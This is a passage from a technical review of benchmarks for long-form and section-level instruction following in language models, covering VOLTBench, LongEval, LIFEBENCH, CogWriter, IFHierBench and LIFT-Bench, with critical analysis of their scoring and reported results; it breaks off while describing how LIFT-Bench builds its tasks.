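When a model stops early, all the later sections are missing. A model asked for 40 sections might stop after ten, sometimes with a closing remark that it hopes the sections are helpful. In one example from He, Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B writes two short chapters and part of a third, then invents a question from the user about the creatures in the story and stops. The unmodified model still wrote only about 10 of 100 sections when the researchers made it always pick the most probable next word, so randomness in choosing words doesn't explain the early stopping.

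Section skipping leaves out the middle of the document. In another example, the model writes chapters 1 to 10, jumps to chapter 40 and prints the end-of-document marker. The output can still satisfy a constraint on chapter 40, but constraints on chapters 11 to 39 have no text to apply to. Skipping can also cause errors if a checker finds sections by counting. In this example, it would test chapter 40, the eleventh chapter in the output, against the instructions for chapter 11. Matching by chapter number avoids this error, but the paper doesn't describe how its own checker matches sections to instructions.

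Repetition may leave the sections in place but ruin their content. In a third example, chapters 1 to 18 are normal, the grammar deteriorates in chapters 19 and 20, and chapter 21 becomes a long string of phrases such as "greatly esteemed" and "highly revered". A model stuck in such a loop may also never reach the next heading. This probably happened to LongWriter 8B in the 500-section story, where it averaged 50,604 words but fewer than 17 sections. That is about 3,000 words per section, 15 times the target. By word count it was the most successful of the unmodified models, but it did not write most of the sections that a localised instruction could name.

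LongWriter-Zero 32B, a later model in the same family that its developers trained for long texts with reinforcement learning, has a similar problem. *POLARIS* (2026) found that 58% of the lines in a typical story by the model were exact copies of earlier lines. The model's median story had almost 11,000 words whether the prompt asked for 2,000 to 3,000 words or 8,000 to 12,000.

He, Yang and colleagues say that models failed about half the time on requests for up to 50 sections, and that none completed a request for more than 50. They connect the failures in later sections to the model's attention to its instructions, and propose changing how it selects words.

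### Contradictions in the paper

The claim that no model completed more than 50 sections can't be true of every task. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.7% on a request for 200 Python functions. By the paper's definition, this score is the number of correct functions divided by the number requested, so at least one run must have produced all 200. The same model averaged about three chapters when asked for a 200-chapter story. The number of sections a model will write evidently depends heavily on what they contain.

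According to the paper's appendix, however, the 99.7% was measured on an output of only two or three sections. That can't be right either, because one wrong function among so few would pull the average far below 99.7%. The section count in the appendix seems to come from the story task, although the 99.7% is for the code task.

The reported story results for LongWriter 8B are also contradictory. According to the appendix, the model consistently and accurately meets the targets, up to 500 sections. In the results tables, it writes 45 of 100 requested sections and fewer than 17 of 500. The main text agrees with the tables, which are more reliable than the appendix here.

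For Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-Mamba 7B, two tables disagree about the 100-section task. The scores in question are for mean length accuracy, which compares a model's average output length with the target:

| Model | Main results | Comparison with the paper's own method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 48.3% |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | 6.5% | 42.1% |

The figures in the main results follow from the word counts beside them. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 350 of 20,000 words, which is just under 2%. A score of 48.3% would require nearly 9,700 words. The second table may come from a different task or prompt, but He, Yang and colleagues don't say so.

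The paper's first two examples of failure may be mislabelled. The paper says that they came from requests for a 40-day diary, and it counts the fantasy story that the model wrote as a further failure. But both outputs begin with a title line in the form given in the story prompt, whereas the diary prompt gives a line for the date. The model may simply have been answering a request for a story.

None of these errors directly affects the constraint results, but those results are harder to check than the others because the paper gives almost no numbers for them. The general decline with length is believable because it appears across models and fits the section counts. Small differences between models in the charts are less trustworthy.

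### Newer models and the 500-section limit

The tested models are now old, and output length has changed more than most things since. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) collected long texts from several GPT models by having them write in parts. GPT-4o mini's essays averaged about 28,000 characters and GPT-5's about 313,000. These figures don't measure single-pass generation, and the texts had no localised instructions, but they do suggest that the early stopping of models at GPT-4o mini's level is a poor guide to later models.

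Repetition has become less common too, at least in open models. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) made models keep writing to a fixed length. At a normal level of randomness, six newer models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 122B, fell into loops less often than the ten models in its main experiment. When randomness was much higher, the newer models diverged from one another in the same way as the older ones.

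Output length would still make VOLTBench's longest task a problem for current models, however well they follow instructions. At LongGenBench's rate of 1.5 tokens per word, the task's 100,000 words come to 150,000 tokens. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and seven other models in November 2026, capped every output at 128,000 tokens. Under that cap, a model that wrote every section at full length would run out of space near section 427, even if it used no tokens for reasoning. It would have written about 85 of the 100 constrained sections, so it would score about 85 even if it followed every instruction in them. The 200-section version needs only about 60,000 tokens and would fit.

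## LongEval: scoring each section against its part of a plan

A first letter, a keyword and a theme are small demands to make of a section. Someone writing from an outline usually has several points to cover in each section, and a length to cover them in. VOLTBench does set a length for every section, but the length accuracy score in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* compares only the total. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval*, score each section on both its points and its length. (They are a different group from the Wu, Hee and colleagues who made LongGenBench.)

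### From a document to a plan

LongEval uses 166 documents that people wrote:

| Type | Documents | Average length | Average plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 50 | 4,754 words | 1,038 words |
| Wikipedia articles | 68 | 3,323 words | 844 words |
| Blog posts | 48 | 2,623 words | 766 words |

Qwen2.5 72B summarised every section of each document in four or five sentences. These summaries form the document's *content plan*, and the models under test must write the full text from it. A postgraduate student checked the plans for a tenth of the documents and found that 88.7% of those plans kept enough of the original.

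Each summary works as a set of localised instructions for one section. It contains several judged constraints, one for each point the section has to cover, and the length target adds a verifiable constraint.

### The scores

Four scores apply to all three types of document. (Others compare particular parts of the text, such as a paper's method section, with the original.)

*Length following* divides the length of each section, $w$, by the length requested for it, $r$, and caps the result at 1:

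$$s = \min\left(\frac{w}{r},\, 1\right)$$

The document's score is the unweighted average of its section scores, so a 100-word section counts as much as a 2,000-word one. A section three times its target length still scores 1.

*Content following* is also scored for each section, but a judge gives the mark, out of 10, after reading the section and its summary, with no formula. A section with little connection to its summary gets 2. One that covers every point, but pads some and doesn't address each properly, gets 5, and one that covers them all clearly gets 7. A 10 also requires "deep academic exploration with rigorous logic". The mark therefore combines how closely a section follows its summary with how good the section is, and it doesn't show how many points were missed.

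The judge reads the whole document to score *redundancy* and *consistency*, because repetition and broken transitions only show up across sections. Consistency covers logical flow and smooth transitions. A high redundancy score means little repetition, despite the name.

The paper reports all of these scores out of 100, but the content scale effectively starts well above zero. Wu, Li and colleagues tested their judge by replacing 90% of the sections in one model's documents with sections from other generated texts, and content following fell only from 88 to 52. If the remaining sections still averaged 88, the replacements averaged about 48. A difference of a few points between two high-scoring models therefore means more than it would on a scale that started at zero.

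### The right total with the wrong sections

Suppose a prompt requests a 2,000-word report in four sections of 500 words each, and the model writes this:

| Section | Requested | Written | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1,100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 500 | 250 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 500 | 150 | 0.30 |
| Whole report | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.70 (average) |

The total length is exactly right, but only one section is the length the prompt requested. Even a score of 0.70 is lenient, since the 600 extra words in section 1 do not lower it.

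A whole-document length test would give this report full marks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, built the most thorough test of that kind. They combined 360 writing tasks with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and three kinds of limit (exactly, at most and at least), which makes 10,800 prompts. For exact lengths, they calculate the deviation $d$, the difference between actual and requested length as a share of the requested length, and convert it to a score:

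$$\text{length score} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5d} & \text{if } d < 0 \\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{if } d \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

A text that is 10% too short scores 61, while one that is 10% too long scores 82 because a user can delete extra words. The four-section report has $d = 0$, so it would score 100.

Of the 26 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, all from 2025 or earlier, o3-mini did best on exact lengths, with an average score of 75.4. GPT-4o averaged 49.1. From 4,096 words upwards, no model consistently scored above 40, which is the score for a text that is 18% too short. One reason may be that the models could not accurately estimate the length of their own texts. When asked to add a word count, they overestimated the long texts, and GLM-4 9B gave counts that matched the requested length, regardless of the text's real length.

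### One pass compared with one section at a time

Wu, Li and colleagues had models write from the plans in two ways. In single-pass generation, the model receives the plan for the whole document and the total length, and writes everything in one response. In the other method, it receives the summary and length target for one section at a time, along with all the sections it has written so far. The paper calls this method "plan-based", although the model has the plan in both methods.

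They compared the two methods for nine models, on the research papers only:

| Model | Length, one pass | Length, by section | Content, one pass | Content, by section | Redundancy, one pass | Redundancy, by section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21 | 93 | 82 | 87 | 82 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13 | 94 | 82 | 84 | 81 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 93 | 81 | 85 | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58 | 98 | 84 | 88 | 40 | 72 |
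| Llama 3.2 1B | 17 | 75 | 71 | 71 | 67 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 89 | 78 | 79 | 69 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 97 | 86 | 86 | 50 | 60 |
| InternLM2.5 7B | 17 | 75 | 75 | 78 | 73 | 60 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 18 | 75 | 75 | 81 | 75 | 62 |

The average score for length rises from 27 to 88, while the score for content following rises only from 79 to 82. Short targets are much easier to hit. In a separate test of single responses, most models fully met targets below 400 words but wrote less than 40% of the requested length when the target was above 4,000.

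The single-pass prompt gave models only a total length, so the length result doesn't show that they ignore section lengths when writing in a single pass. Writing by section changed both the number of requests and the detail of the length instructions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The content scores for single-pass writing are also less impressive than they look. If GPT-4o's length score of 21 is roughly the percentage of the requested length that it wrote, its papers averaged about 1,000 words, about as long as the plans. A model could cover most of a plan's points in that length just by rephrasing the plan.

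Wu, Li and colleagues write that single-pass texts were short and highly redundant, but on their scoring scale five of the nine models repeated themselves more when they wrote by section. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 82 to 66. Those five models wrote very little in one pass, however, and a short text has less room for repetition. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, the only models to write more than half the requested length in one pass, repeated themselves less when they wrote by section. A fair comparison would need texts of equal length.

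### Why test single-pass writing at all?

If software requests each section separately, as early applications did, the instructions for a section apply to the whole of a short response, which is the case current models handle best. The software can also check each section and ask for another attempt.

Checking each section could improve compliance substantially. Suppose a model meets all of a section's constraints 80% of the time and its misses are independent. Only about 1% of single-pass attempts at a 20-section document would then comply in every section. If a program checks each section and allows up to three tries, the figure rises to about 85%, with an average of 1.24 requests per section. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a model that misreads an instruction once may well misread it again, and because judges make mistakes, whereas the calculation assumes a perfect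 check.

Developers have used plans to generate long documents for some time. *LongWriter* (2024) describes a pipeline that splits a writing task into paragraphs, assigns each one main points and a word count, has a model write them in order, and joins the results.

But splitting creates a problem with global instructions. If the bookshop report must stay under 600 words, no single section can ensure that by itself, so the software has to divide the limit among the sections. Periodic instructions also have to be turned into instructions for particular sections. If a garden is due every ten floors, the request for floor 40 has to mention it. If a model prepares these requests, it can leave out an instruction before any writing starts.

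Wan, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *A Cognitive Writing Perspective for Constrained Long-Form Text Generation*, tested this approach on the short version of LongGenBench. In their system, CogWriter, a model turns the prompt into a plan with an entry for each floor, block or week, and checks the plan against the instructions. The model then writes all the units in parallel, in separate requests, and a final step corrects their lengths. Average accuracy on the localised instructions rose from 47% to 74% for GPT-4o, and from 39% to 55% for GPT-4o mini.

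GPT-4o's completion rate rose by 29 points, so part of its gain may come from units that it would otherwise have left out. That can't explain much of the gain for GPT-4o mini, which already wrote 97% of its units in LongGenBench's own single-pass tests. Much of its gain seems to come from planning. When Wan and colleagues removed the step that revises each unit's plan before writing, accuracy fell from 55% to 45%, undoing most of the rise from 39%. They did not test the full plan with single-pass writing, so the effect of separate requests alone is unknown.

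A later comparison found smaller gains for some models. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HiFlow*, ran CogWriter as a rival to their own system, again on LongGenBench:

| Model | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy with CogWriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 43.7% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8% | 41.9% |

GPT-4o mini gained two points here, compared with 16 in the original paper. Llama 3.1 8B gained 15, although Wan and colleagues had found that it struggled to write coherent plans. These inconsistent results leave the size of the benefit uncertain. Researchers also have less reason to make a competing method perform as well as it can.

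### Continuity, repetition and cost

The main argument against writing sections separately is that they may not fit together. *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes this problem in a research agent built by LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI agents. In early versions, several agents wrote sections of a report in parallel. This was fast, but the reports were "disjoint" because the agents weren't well coordinated. The team kept the parallel agents for research but switched to writing the report in one pass. This is a first-hand account of a real product, but it includes no measurements.

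Zhu and colleagues measured continuity and found no loss. With CogWriter, GPT-4o mini's average score for text quality rose from 76.1 to 76.9, and its score for memory consistency, one part of that average, rose from 75.6 to 76.8. LongGenBench is an easy test of continuity, though, because the description of floor 61 hardly depends on that of floor 60, whereas a chapter of a novel or a step in an argument depends heavily on what came before. Neither CogWriter experiment scored repetition separately.

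Showing the model everything it has written so far, as LongEval does, should help with both problems, but it is expensive. If a document has $n$ sections of $t$ tokens each, the model has to take in this many tokens of earlier text:

$$t\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (n-1)) = \frac{t\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

For a skyscraper with 100 floors of 225 tokens each, that means reading about 1.1 million tokens to write 22,500. CogWriter avoids this by writing the units in parallel, but its planning and checking still used about ten times as many tokens in total as single-pass writing, and 2.8 times as many output tokens. Some of that increase comes from finishing documents that the single-pass models left incomplete. Because its requests ran in parallel, CogWriter took only about half as long as single-pass writing.

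*RH-RAG* (2026) describes a compromise that takes less compute. Its writing model receives one or two sentences about the previous section and a running summary of the whole document, so the input stays short. A summary can preserve the main facts, but it probably won't stop the model from reusing a phrase or an example that the summary left out.

Developers still disagree about which method is better. *Mind2Report* (2026) describes an agent that writes commercial reports section by section with the earlier text in view, partly to keep the sections coherent. The research agent in *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) writes its report in a single pass, also for consistency. A fixed plan may also cause problems. In *IS-CoT*, Sun, Sun and colleagues found that reasoning models write much worse when the target length is above 2,000 words. They blame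 plans made entirely in advance, and propose that the model alternate between planning and writing.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of writing sections separately on how well models follow instructions for particular sections. LongEval sets no verifiable constraints on its sections except length, so it doesn't test requirements such as keywords or languages. CogWriter changes both the planning and the writing at once. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give one model the same plan and the same section-level constraints, including lengths, under both methods, and report repetition, continuity and compute alongside the share of constraints met.

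## IFHierBench: instructions nested inside parts of a response

In the long-document benchmarks, each part belongs directly to the document, like a floor in a skyscraper or a section in a report. Parts can also contain smaller parts with their own instructions. For example, the Highlights subsection of the finance report's Executive Summary had to mention "YoY". That constraint has a *nested scope* because it applies to a part inside another part.

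Mao and Chen built IFHierBench, published in July 2026, after finding many nested requirements in prompts on GitHub. It has 600 prompts, 150 at each of four depths. Depth-0 prompts have no nesting, such as a request for a poem about a curious cat, all in lowercase. At depth 1, a constraint can apply to the text under one heading. One depth-3 prompt requires a riddle in JSON, with item 2 of a list in lowercase. The list is in the "Sources" field, which is inside the "target_audience" field. Code checks all 35 types of constraint, so the benchmark needs no judge.

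Most of the outputs are short, so the benchmark tests nesting with little influence from length. A low score is no evidence of how a model handles chapter 12 of a novel.

### From a task to a tree of constraints

One example in the paper is a news brief. The response has to be a JSON object with two fields, and its constraints form a tree:

- **Whole response:** has the fields "headline" and "bullets"
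  - **Headline:** contains "report" and "policy"; has at most 60 characters
  - **Bullets:** is a list of three items
    - **Each item:** has at most 15 words

The limit on each item is two levels down, so this is a depth-2 prompt. If the limit counts once per item, the prompt has seven constraints.

Mao and Chen generate such prompts in four steps:

1. A language model takes an existing prompt and removes every instruction on format, length or style, which leaves a bare task. It also suggests keywords, headings and field names that suit the task.
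2. A program draws a random tree of constraints of the required depth.
3. The program fills in the values, such as the two keywords for the headline.
4. Templates turn each constraint into a sentence and usually merge sentences about the same part. The headline's two constraints become a single sentence in the final prompt.

A random tree could easily be impossible to satisfy, so the program has two safeguards. A *conflict matrix* records which types of constraint can't share a scope. Without it, a headline might have to be both all capitals and all lowercase. *Feasibility bounds* keep the length limits achievable, since a ten-character headline can't contain both "report" and "policy".

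These safeguards make it possible to satisfy the prompts, but the prompts are still unnatural. For example, a real user is unlikely to need a riddle whose target audience contains a list of three sources. Mao and Chen acknowledge that their prompts are phrased more uniformly than real ones.

### Finding a part before testing it

The checker follows the same tree. For the news brief, it reads the response as JSON and looks for the "headline" field. If the field exists, the checker counts the characters in its value and searches the value for the two words. It then counts the items in "bullets" and the words in each item.

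In the notation for localised tests, $e(D,p)$ is the text that a search of document $D$ returns for part $p$. A nested scope needs one search inside another. To apply constraint $c$ to part $p_2$ inside part $p_1$, the checker computes

$$c\big(e(e(D,p_1),p_2)\big)$$

and each further level adds another search. If any search finds nothing, the constraint fails, along with every other constraint inside the missing part.

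One mistake can therefore make a response fail many constraints. Suppose a model writes a perfect headline but calls the second field "points" instead of "bullets". The response fails the field-name constraint, the item-count constraint and all three word limits, so it meets two of the seven constraints, however good its bullets are. If the response isn't valid JSON, it meets none.

This rule makes sense for software that reads the output, since a program that needs the "bullets" field can't use one called "points". But it is a harsh measure of how many instructions a model disobeyed.

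Small models often make mistakes of this kind. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a word game around language models that run on a phone, describes models that put valid JSON inside code fences, which makes a strict parser reject the whole response. The fences still appeared in 20% to 30% of responses after the developers added an instruction not to use them. The models also applied an instruction about the content to the JSON field names and translated them into the language of the game, so "word" became "palabra".

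### Results by depth

Mao and Chen tested seven models. These are their prompt-level scores, the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint:

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
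| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 48.7% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 14.7% |

Every model loses between 37 and 53 points at the first level of nesting, far more than at either of the next two. Mao and Chen suggest this is because training prompts are mostly flat, which is plausible, but they don't test it.

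For the bottom four models, the overall score mostly reflects how well they handle flat prompts. A quarter of the prompts are flat, so Kimi K2.5's 52.0% at depth 0 contributes 13 points to its overall score of 14.7%. This may also explain why *ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrow range of scores for other models, since a model that passed 60% of the flat prompts and none of the others would score 15%. Seed 2.0 Pro, the best of the five large models in that paper's IFHierBench tests, scored 22.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 14.3%, slightly below the 15.0% of Qwen3 4B, a very small model.

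The instruction-level scores, which give the share of individual constraints met, look quite different:

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.2% | 59.8% | 59.7% | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.4% | 43.9% | 20.5% | 7.9% | 24.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85.3% | 45.1% | 29.0% | 23.1% | 33.7% |
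| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% | 42.4% | 35.7% | 31.4% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 66.5% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 13.9% | 22.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.7% | 28.2% | 22.7% | 35.1% | 33.0% |

This score rises from depth 2 to depth 3 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5 met a larger share of the constraints in the most deeply nested prompts than in prompts with one level of nesting, but it fully satisfied fewer of the deeply nested ones.

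### Deeper prompts have more constraints

The most likely reason is that deeper prompts contain more constraints, which lowers prompt-level accuracy even if no single constraint is harder to meet. A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time, with independent misses, would satisfy only 54% of twelve-constraint prompts ($0.95^{12} = 0.54$), whether or not the constraints are nested.

The two tables contain enough information to work out how the constraints are spread across the depths. Let $s_d$ be the share of all constraints that belong to prompts of depth $d$, and $A_d$ a model's instruction-level accuracy at that depth. The overall accuracy is the weighted average

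$$A = s_0A_0 + s_1A_1 + s_2A_2 + s_3A_3$$

All seven models answered the same prompts, so each depth's share of the constraints is the same in every row, and seven rows are more than enough to find the four shares. The best fit is about 7% of the constraints at depth 0, 20% at depth 1, 31% at depth 2 and 42% at depth 3, which reproduces every model's overall score to within 0.1 points. Each depth has 150 prompts, so a depth-3 prompt has on average about six times as many constraints as a depth-0 prompt.

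The scores also imply a minimum number of constraints per prompt at each depth. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 32 of the 150 flat prompts, so it missed at least 32 constraints. Its misses were 7% of all the constraints at depth 0, so there were at least about 450 constraints, or three per prompt. The averages for the four depths must then be at least about 3, 9, 13 and 18. The sample prompts in the paper are shorter, with one constraint at depth 0 and six or seven at depth 3, but the ratio is similar.

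If GPT-5.5 followed each of 18 constraints independently at its depth-0 rate of 95.2%, its prompt-level score would be 41%. Its actual score at depth 3 is 35.3%, which could suggest that the low score is almost entirely due to the number of constraints rather than nesting.

Adding constraints can lower success even more than this calculation predicts, because extra constraints also make each one harder to meet. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) gave models 216 writing tasks with between one and ten flat constraints on each, keeping the task itself the same. When they multiplied the success rates for single constraints, their predictions for ten at once were wrong by 34 percentage points on average. The average error fell to two points when they instead used each constraint's success rate in the presence of nine others. In a similar test on short programs,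 Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when there were five others.

Treating misses as independent therefore works well on flat prompts, provided that the success rates come from prompts of the same size, but it fails on IFHierBench. GPT-5.5 met 66.9% of its constraints at depth 3. If its misses were independent, it would have satisfied about one 18-constraint prompt in 1,400, but it satisfied more than one in three. Its misses must be concentrated in certain responses where many constraints fail together, and a missing container would have that effect.

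### Constraints the checker never reached

Mao and Chen's ranking of the hardest constraint types supports this explanation. These are the five types with the lowest pass rates:

| Constraint on | All seven models | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 53.5% | 90.1% | 68.2% | 77.8% | 24–32% |
| Number of words | 67.3% | 96.7% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 37–49% |
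| First word of a given paragraph | 73.2% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 82.1% | 31–66% |
| Value from a fixed set | 75.6% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 84.6% | 47–80% |
| Number of sentences | 81.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% | 85.8% | 62–71% |

These rates are too high to fit the overall results. The seven models met about 40% of all constraints on average, yet they met 53.5% of even the hardest type, and an overall average can't be lower than the lowest rate for any type. The ranking must therefore leave out constraints whose container failed, while the main scores count them as misses. LongGenBench's STIC-1 and STIC-2 differ in the same way.

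The difference between the two roughly indicates how many constraints the checker could not test. If GPT-5.5 met about 95% of the constraints in parts the checker could find, which fits its results on the hardest types, then the checker found the part for about 63% of constraints at depths 1 and 2, and 70% at depth 3. On the same assumption, the checker found the part for between 60% and 64% of constraints for Claude Opus 4.6 at all three depths.

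For the two strongest models, then, something goes wrong with the containers for roughly a third of the constraints in nested prompts, about as often with one level of nesting as with three. That explains the steep drop at depth 1. The slower decline afterwards is to be expected as the number of constraints grows. These models seem to have trouble with some kinds of container rather than with depth itself. For example, if a model wrapped its JSON in code fences and the checker didn't allow for them, every JSON prompt would fail at any depth. Separate scores for JSON, headings, lists and labelled sections would show whether one format is responsible.

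Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, seems to lose more containers as the nesting gets deeper. Its instruction-level accuracy drops by about half from depth 1 to depth 2 and by more than half from depth 2 to depth 3.

Among the constraints that the checker reached, models struggle most with counting. Mao and Chen note that IFEval checks word counts and the first word of a paragraph but not character counts, so developers have probably trained their models less on character counts. Models also read and write word fragments instead of letters, which probably makes characters harder to count. The paper's discussion describes the length constraints as exact counts, but its list of constraint types defines them more loosely, with a range for characters and a minimum, maximum or exact number for words. The headline's limit of 60 characters fits the looser definition. The fourth type in the table may rank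 there partly by chance, because the percentages for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1 are all consistent with a sample of just 17 constraints.

### Why Gemini 3 Flash scores lower on single constraints

Gemini 3 Flash satisfied 33.2% of prompts completely but met only 24.1% of individual constraints. Since a response that satisfies its prompt meets all of its constraints, both figures can be correct only if the number of constraints varies between prompts.

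But instruction-level accuracy gives more weight to prompts with more constraints. Suppose a model answers two prompts. The first has three constraints, and the response meets them all. The second has 18, but the response isn't valid JSON, so it meets none. Prompt-level accuracy is one out of two, or 50%, while instruction-level accuracy is three out of 21, or 14%.

Mao and Chen explain the result by saying that Gemini 3 Flash tends to miss the structure entirely and so fails everything inside it. But the result also depends on 42% of the constraints being in depth-3 prompts, where the model does worst. The tables show that at each depth, its instruction-level score is higher than its prompt-level score. If the four depths counted equally, its instruction-level accuracy would be 38.2%, well above its prompt-level score.

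Mao and Chen instead see scattered failures on single constraints in DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6. That description is doubtful for Qwen3.6, which met only 13.9% of its constraints at depth 3. Many of its responses must have failed almost entirely, much like those of Gemini 3 Flash.

### Other evidence on depth

A cleaner test would keep the number of constraints fixed and change only the depth. Wen and colleagues come closer to this, because they report the success rate for individual constraints by type of scope, so a prompt with many constraints doesn't fail as a whole. Their judge also works out how to find each part from the response itself instead of relying on a fixed format. They distinguish global constraints, constraints that select parts in one step (such as "every paragraph" or "the first sentence") and nested ones that combine steps (such as "the final sentence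 of every paragraph"). The middle column below is the average of their three one-step types:

| Model | Global | One step | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 75.1% | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.5% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5% | 48.2% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% | 45.0% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 58.3% | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.7% | 39.8% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.0% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

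Every model scores 10 to 17 points lower on constraints that apply to part of the response than on those that apply to the whole response. Nesting lowers the scores of the five larger models by at most about three more points, and doesn't lower Seed 2.0 Pro's score at all. The two small models lose four and seven points. Seed 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro score lowest on constraints that apply to every unit of some kind, such as every sentence, although Wen and colleagues write that performance is lowest on nested scopes.

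The comparison is imperfect because a constraint on every sentence fails if one sentence breaks it, so the number of sentences still matters, and the requirements in the three groups may not be equally difficult. Still, it agrees with the IFHierBench results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 that most of the decline occurs between constraints on the whole response and those one level below it.

Tests of structured output give conflicting results on the effect of depth. *LatentMD* (2026) found that nine models produced valid JSON every time, even with five or more levels of nesting, although valid JSON can still lack a required field. *Structure-BiEval* (2026), which scores content as well as structure, reports a sharp decline beyond three levels. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.93 on simple tasks to 0.69 on nested ones, and DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 67.6%. That decline starts at about the depth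 where IFHierBench stops, so it can't explain the drop at depth 1.

### Reasoning before the answer

Mao and Chen examined the long reasoning that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote before answering the 150 depth-3 prompts. They wanted to know whether the models plan *depth-first*, finishing everything inside one part before starting the next, or *breadth-first*, covering all the parts at one level before going deeper. For the news brief, a model planning depth-first would work out the headline's keywords and length before turning to the bullets.

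For each constraint, the researchers picked a distinctive phrase, such as a field name or a number, and noted where it first appeared in the reasoning. They then checked which of the two orders the sequence resembled more. Claude Opus 4.6 usually began by copying out the constraints as a numbered list, so they removed that list before making this comparison. Opus's reasoning was closer to depth-first order on 67% of prompts, and GPT-5.5's was on 62%.

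The models may have followed the order of the prompt. The news brief prompt lists all the headline's constraints before those on the bullets, and the sample depth-3 prompt is also in depth-first order. A model that worked through either prompt from top to bottom would appear to plan depth-first, even without using the tree structure.

Mao and Chen also write that these two models keep some accuracy at depth 3 because they reason about the constraints first. Their experiment can't show this, since they didn't run either model with less reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before it answers, and it satisfied only 2.7% of the depth-3 prompts. Harada and colleagues found better evidence that reasoning helps, though on flat prompts. DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the reasoning step, and o3-mini did best at its highest reasoning setting.

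The seven models didn't run under equal conditions either. Mao and Chen set GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to high reasoning effort, which partly explains their lead over the others. They ran Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 on a single graphics card in 4-bit versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The compression probably made little difference. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.1 on IFEval in a 3-bit version, 80.3 in 4-bit and 78.8 in 8-bit. But IFEval's prompts don't nest instructions, and nobody has shown that compression is equally harmless when a single wrong field name can fail half the response.

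## LIFT-Bench: constraints on one section compared with constraints on the whole text

In IFHierBench, deeper prompts also have more constraints, so it is hard to separate the effect of depth from that of the number of constraints. LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 Labs published in October 2026, compares constraint densities more cleanly by presenting the same outlines several times, with more constraints on each section each time. It also includes flat prompts, whose constraints apply to the whole text. Its most surprising result is that nearly all the models did worse on these than when the constraints applied to single sections.

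The benchmark has 784 tasks, and in each one the model drafts a document on a given topic. The prompt includes an outline in 604 of them, and the other 180 are flat.

### From a topic to a prompt

Suppose the topic is ice hockey. The outline might have a title and three sections, with these constraints:

- **Rules:** explain the offside rule; use the word "puck" three to six times
- **Equipment:** compare what skaters and goalkeepers wear in a table; include at least one emoji
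- **History:** write the text in Spanish

The software that builds such tasks works in six steps:

1. It takes a topic from a list of important Wikipedia articles.
2. It draws a random skeleton, a tree of headings with no words in them yet. A heading can have up to three subheadings in a short outline and up to five in a long one.
3. A language model, Qwen2.5 32B, fills in headings that suit the topic. The software drops the task if the result doesn't match the skeleton.
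4. Separate programs, one for each type of constraint, suggest constraints for each section. None of them sees what the others suggest.
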